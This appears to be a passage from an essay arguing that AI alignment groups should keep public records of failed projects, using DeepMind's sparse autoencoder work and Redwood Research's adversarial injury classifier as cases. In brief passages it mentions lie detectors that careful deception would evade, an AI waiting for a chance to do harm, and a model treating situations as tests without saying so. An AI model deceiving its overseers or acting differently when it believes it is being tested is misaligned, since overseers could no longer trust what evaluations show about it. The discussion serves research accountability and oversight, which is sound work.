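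A failed bet can also contain avoidable mistakes. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, Smith and colleagues now think they made "significant tactical errors". They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity from a few units, without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. As a result, they learned little in the first six months about whether the technique could do what they hoped. Measuring progress this way belongs on a list of mistakes even if the bet on sparse autoencoders was a good one.

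### Disputed verdicts

DeepMind's test clearly showed that a simple linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, but researchers still disagreed about what this was evidence against.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a sparse autoencoder that found every concept correctly might have lost to a linear probe, because a detector that used only a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar prompts. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to sort prompts. He therefore thinks that if the probe wins, people should mostly conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had believed. He also thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

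Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had other reasons for changing his mind, including the flaws researchers kept finding in sparse autoencoders and how contrived the few successes seemed. He would have been happy if the autoencoder had come close, but the size of the gap suggested to him that it hadn't found the right concepts. He added that his own team disagreed about how much the test should count.

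Smith and colleagues, who ran the test, had already conceded part of Marks's point by saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

The argument became clearer when another commenter compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into rough groups and is useful for a first look. Marks realized that many colleagues had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of what goes on inside a model, and he agreed that they had a lot to reconsider. He had wanted only a rough understanding that was good enough for some safety work. To show that this was his old view, he quoted a private message and a description of his research from April 2024. If there had been a dated public statement of that view, he would not have needed to quote them, and the dispute might have been shorter.

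Later research has made a single verdict even less likely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random. The partly random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts from a few units (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). The trained autoencoders may have learned little, but Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found anything meaningful. A group that had recorded a success based on those scores would have to reopen the entry.

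Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that many disagreements about sparse autoencoders come from asking different questions. Researchers may ask whether an autoencoder recovers the structure that is really there, whether its units have clear meanings, whether the model itself uses them, or whether they help with a practical task, and the answers can differ. Results also depend on which method the autoencoder is compared with. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, a direct method scored 84.5 and a similar method using an autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think the gap shows that the autoencoder was at fault.

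Researchers disagree just as much about the wider field. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "is probably dead". Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the premise behind sparse autoencoders, which is that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. He argues that the field misread the early evidence for this. He reports that after ordinary design improvements to an early image model, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If he is right, sparse autoencoders were mostly a solution to the wrong problem, though he calls his argument a working hypothesis.

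It would be premature to list interpretability as a failure, because other interpretability methods have also had some success. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in plain English and a second to rebuild the activity from the description, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who include Marks, were evaluating their own method, though they confirmed the findings by other means. Lindsey adds that Anthropic's investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

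Sparse autoencoders haven't simply failed either, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them "a valuable tool". The best way to handle such a case is to give each claim its own verdict:

| Claim about sparse autoencoders | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| They can give a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts | Nanda, Smith and colleagues think this is still far out of reach |
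| They detect harmful requests better than simpler methods | They did worse than a linear probe in DeepMind's test |
| High scores on standard measures show that they have found real concepts | Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores from partly random versions |
| They help researchers notice things they weren't looking for | DeepMind's team found flaws in its own training data this way |

People can still argue about how much each row matters, but they would at least be arguing about the same claim.

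### Distant results

Alignment agendas aim to make future AI systems safe, so their success may be decades away. Even if powerful AI arrives and nothing terrible happens, it may be impossible to tell which agendas helped.

Proxy tasks are a partial answer. Nanda, Smith and colleagues look for another task if success on the current one wouldn't make them believe they were closer to the final goal. They also limit how long a project can run without such a test. For open-ended exploration, they aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and they advise extending the deadline no more than once.

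A group might still pick a proxy that is too easy or too far from the real problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that planned its deception carefully. Redwood's classifier had a similar gap. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, pointed out that the classifier let injuries through by mistake, whereas the AI system he feared would wait for a chance to do harm. He guessed that the differences made the project about half as useful, not a hundredth as useful. A group should include that kind of estimate in its entry, so readers don't mistake a result on the proxy for one on the real problem.

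Richard Ngo, who has been pressing the field to account for its failures, doubts that the most important research can work this way. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of theories they had not yet thought of. Nanda and colleagues accept that he might be right about the biggest breakthroughs, and disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. But they think researchers more often persist too long with a bad idea than give up too early on a good one.

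For an agenda that will take many years, a group could list a few nearer claims with dates and leave the main claim open. If it missed the nearer ones, it could continue without declaring the agenda a failure, but it would have to explain why. Where theoretical work has no useful proxy, the group could still report every year or two whether it believed in the agenda as much as before, which is roughly what MIRI's Nate Soares did in 2020.

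### Secret work

MIRI kept most of its research private, and Conjecture had a policy for handling dangerous information. Both worried that some alignment results could help other people build more powerful AI. A full account of a failed project could have the same effect if it explained which parts had worked.

A group that keeps its method secret can still publish the project's dates, cost and outcome. It could also show its predictions to an outsider it trusts, or publish a digital fingerprint of them, which is a short code computed from a document. The code reveals practically nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that nobody has changed them. Funders could then hold the group to its original claim. Other researchers would gain very little, because they still wouldn't know which approach to avoid. The group could also leave a secret project off the list.

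Research groups may usually leave work unpublished for reasons other than the danger of publishing it. Redwood's critics suspected that the group didn't want to spend time writing for outsiders, and that some of its leaders worried about publishing weak research. They thought danger had nothing to do with it. A list entry would take far less time than a full write-up, which the critics estimated takes only 10 to 20% of the time spent on a project.

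Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, already knew much more about Redwood than the public. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran, and Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, was on Redwood's board in 2021. The critics feared that these ties would make it hard for the funder to judge Redwood impartially. If they were right, a private report to the funder would be a poor substitute for a public entry.

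### Would a list punish ambition?

The same critique shows how a list of failures might discourage difficult research. The anonymous critics counted about $21 million in funding for Redwood, a third of it for the shared office, and called the group's research output "underwhelming" for the money. They found the failure of the classifier project "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend AI systems against deliberately misleading inputs, with little success. On a standard test with images, the best defense still failed more than half the time against changes that people could barely see. Redwood had taken on a harder version of the problem, in which an attacker could write anything. The critics thought Redwood could have saved time and money by reading more of the earlier work and talking to experts.

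Steinhardt replied that their method would make any ambitious research program look bad, especially early on. He argued that after a failure, someone can always explain why it was obvious. People had told him that many of his most successful projects would fail, and if they had been right, the critics could have written the same thing about him. When the DeepMind team changed direction, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability likewise called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had published his doubts years earlier, which makes his claim stronger than one made only after the result.

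Steinhardt thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but worked on it badly. It had taken on two hard goals at once, stopping an unrestricted attacker and using a definition of failure that only people could apply, although it cared mainly about the first. In the later work on simpler tasks, the team lost a few weeks to a problem that other researchers already knew about. He thought the team should have been able to give up after one or two months instead of several.

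The critics agreed that the choice of problem wasn't the mistake and revised their post to make this clear. They still thought Redwood should have read more first, but admitted that too much reading can make researchers dismiss good ideas.

Steinhardt is right that an unexplained failure is a poor reason to blame anyone. But his comment is a good model for a mistakes list, because he separates the risk Redwood took from the errors it made and says what it should have done differently. A group could publish a similar comment about itself and still take on difficult projects.

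Stated odds would also protect ambitious groups. One common way to grade a prediction, the Brier score, is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A group that honestly gives a long shot a 5% chance can expect this score:

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

A group that honestly gives an easy project a 95% chance can expect the same score, so neither group gains by choosing easier work. But donors may prefer to fund the project with the 95% chance even if success on the long shot would be worth a hundred times as much, and a group that knows this has a reason to exaggerate its chances.

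### A possible entry

The entry below is invented, and Redwood had no part in writing it. It takes the dates and remedies from GiveWell's format and adds fields to deal with the difficulties above. Others may well have proposed something similar.

| Field | Entry for Redwood's classifier | On the public record? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Adversarial training can produce a filter that, as far as anyone can tell, never lets through a sentence in which someone gets hurt, with little loss of quality | Yes |
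| Date | Work began in August 2021 | Yes |
| Stated odds | Blank | No; Redwood gave none in its announcement or its two later posts |
| What would count as failure | Someone can find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury | Partly; Redwood set no figure |
| Result | The rate of random failures hardly changed, and a researcher found a severe failure in about 40 minutes | Yes |
| Who judged it | Redwood, then its critics and an adviser | Partly; they disagreed about the cause, and nobody had the job of deciding |
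| What changed | Redwood moved to simpler tasks, then stopped | Partly; the explanation is in a forum comment, without an exact date |
| Next review date | Blank | No |

The most important omission is an estimate of the project's chance of success. If Redwood had put it at 10% in 2021, critics couldn't have cited the project's failure as evidence of poor judgment, but they would have had a much better case if Redwood had said 80%. Without a figure, nobody can say how far this was a failed bet and how far it was overconfidence.

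In a public question session in October 2021, someone asked Redwood Research's staff to imagine that by 2027 Redwood had used up hundreds of years of researchers' time and achieved nothing useful, and to explain what had happened. A staff member suggested that Redwood might have worked badly, that its projects might have failed despite good work, or that they might have succeeded but turned out not to matter. The staff member added that a failed project would seem most like a real failure if Redwood could have known the reason beforehand, which is close to GiveWell's test of whether a mistake was preventable. The staff member gave no probabilities, although elsewhere in the session Redwood staff put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%.

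The standard for failure was also vague. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, wrote in 2021 that he was unsure how reliable the system needed to be. His tentative goal was "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". (A success rate of 99.9% has three nines.) Christiano seems to have had ten to thirty nines in mind. Redwood's final estimate was a success rate of 99.998%, which has four. That is far short of Christiano's standard, and whether it met Shlegeris's depends on what counts as novel and interesting.

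Academic review doesn't fill the gap, because referees decide whether a paper is worth publishing, and a group could pass that test while failing at its own goal. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted the paper by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describing the work. Steinhardt noted that this made the project a success by academic standards, and that the reviewers seemed to like a different part of it from the one Redwood cared about most.

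### Other ways to keep a record

A list of entries like this is only one option, and each of the others does something better.

| Format | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Gives the most detail about what happened and why | The group chooses when to write it and seldom returns to it |
| Registered predictions | Fix the odds before anyone knows the result | Need a question that someone can settle |
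| Outside audit | Can reveal problems that staff missed or wouldn't publish | Takes a lot of work and covers one moment |
| List kept by a third party | Covers many groups and survives if one of them closes | Depends on what the groups are willing to disclose |

Retrospectives are the best format for explaining a result, and a list entry could link to one. DeepMind's account of its autoencoder tests, for example, would not fit into an entry's eight fields.

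Registered predictions work best for failed bets, but people tend to predict whatever is easiest to settle. For example, LessWrong shows a prediction market's 45% chance that the announcement by Nanda, Smith and colleagues will be among the top fifty posts of 2025, which depends on how readers rank the post. A forecast of whether the team's new approach will work would be far more useful, but someone would have to decide what "work" means and who judges it.

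The critique of Redwood was an outside audit, so it could include judgments that Redwood would probably not have published itself. For example, some of the critics had seen Redwood's unpublished research and thought it was generally worse than the published work. But readers couldn't check this judgment, and the critics' anonymity made their expertise hard to assess. The critics showed Redwood a draft and kept a public log of their corrections. After publication, they clarified the funding figures and removed a complaint about an incident that had happened somewhere else.

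Part of a third-party list already exists. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* covers the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. It names some of the people involved, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on it, and links to published research and eight critiques or assessments, including the DeepMind team's own announcement that it was changing course. A newcomer can therefore find the case against the agenda next to the work, which few groups would arrange on their own websites. Shallow Review would need the researchers' help to add what they expected at the start.

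The most practical arrangement is probably for researchers to write down the claim, the odds and the test for failure when they start, and for someone outside the group to judge the result and keep the list. A funder could ask for the claim, odds and test in every grant application. Applicants would be tempted to inflate their odds, so the funder would also have to check how earlier predictions had turned out.
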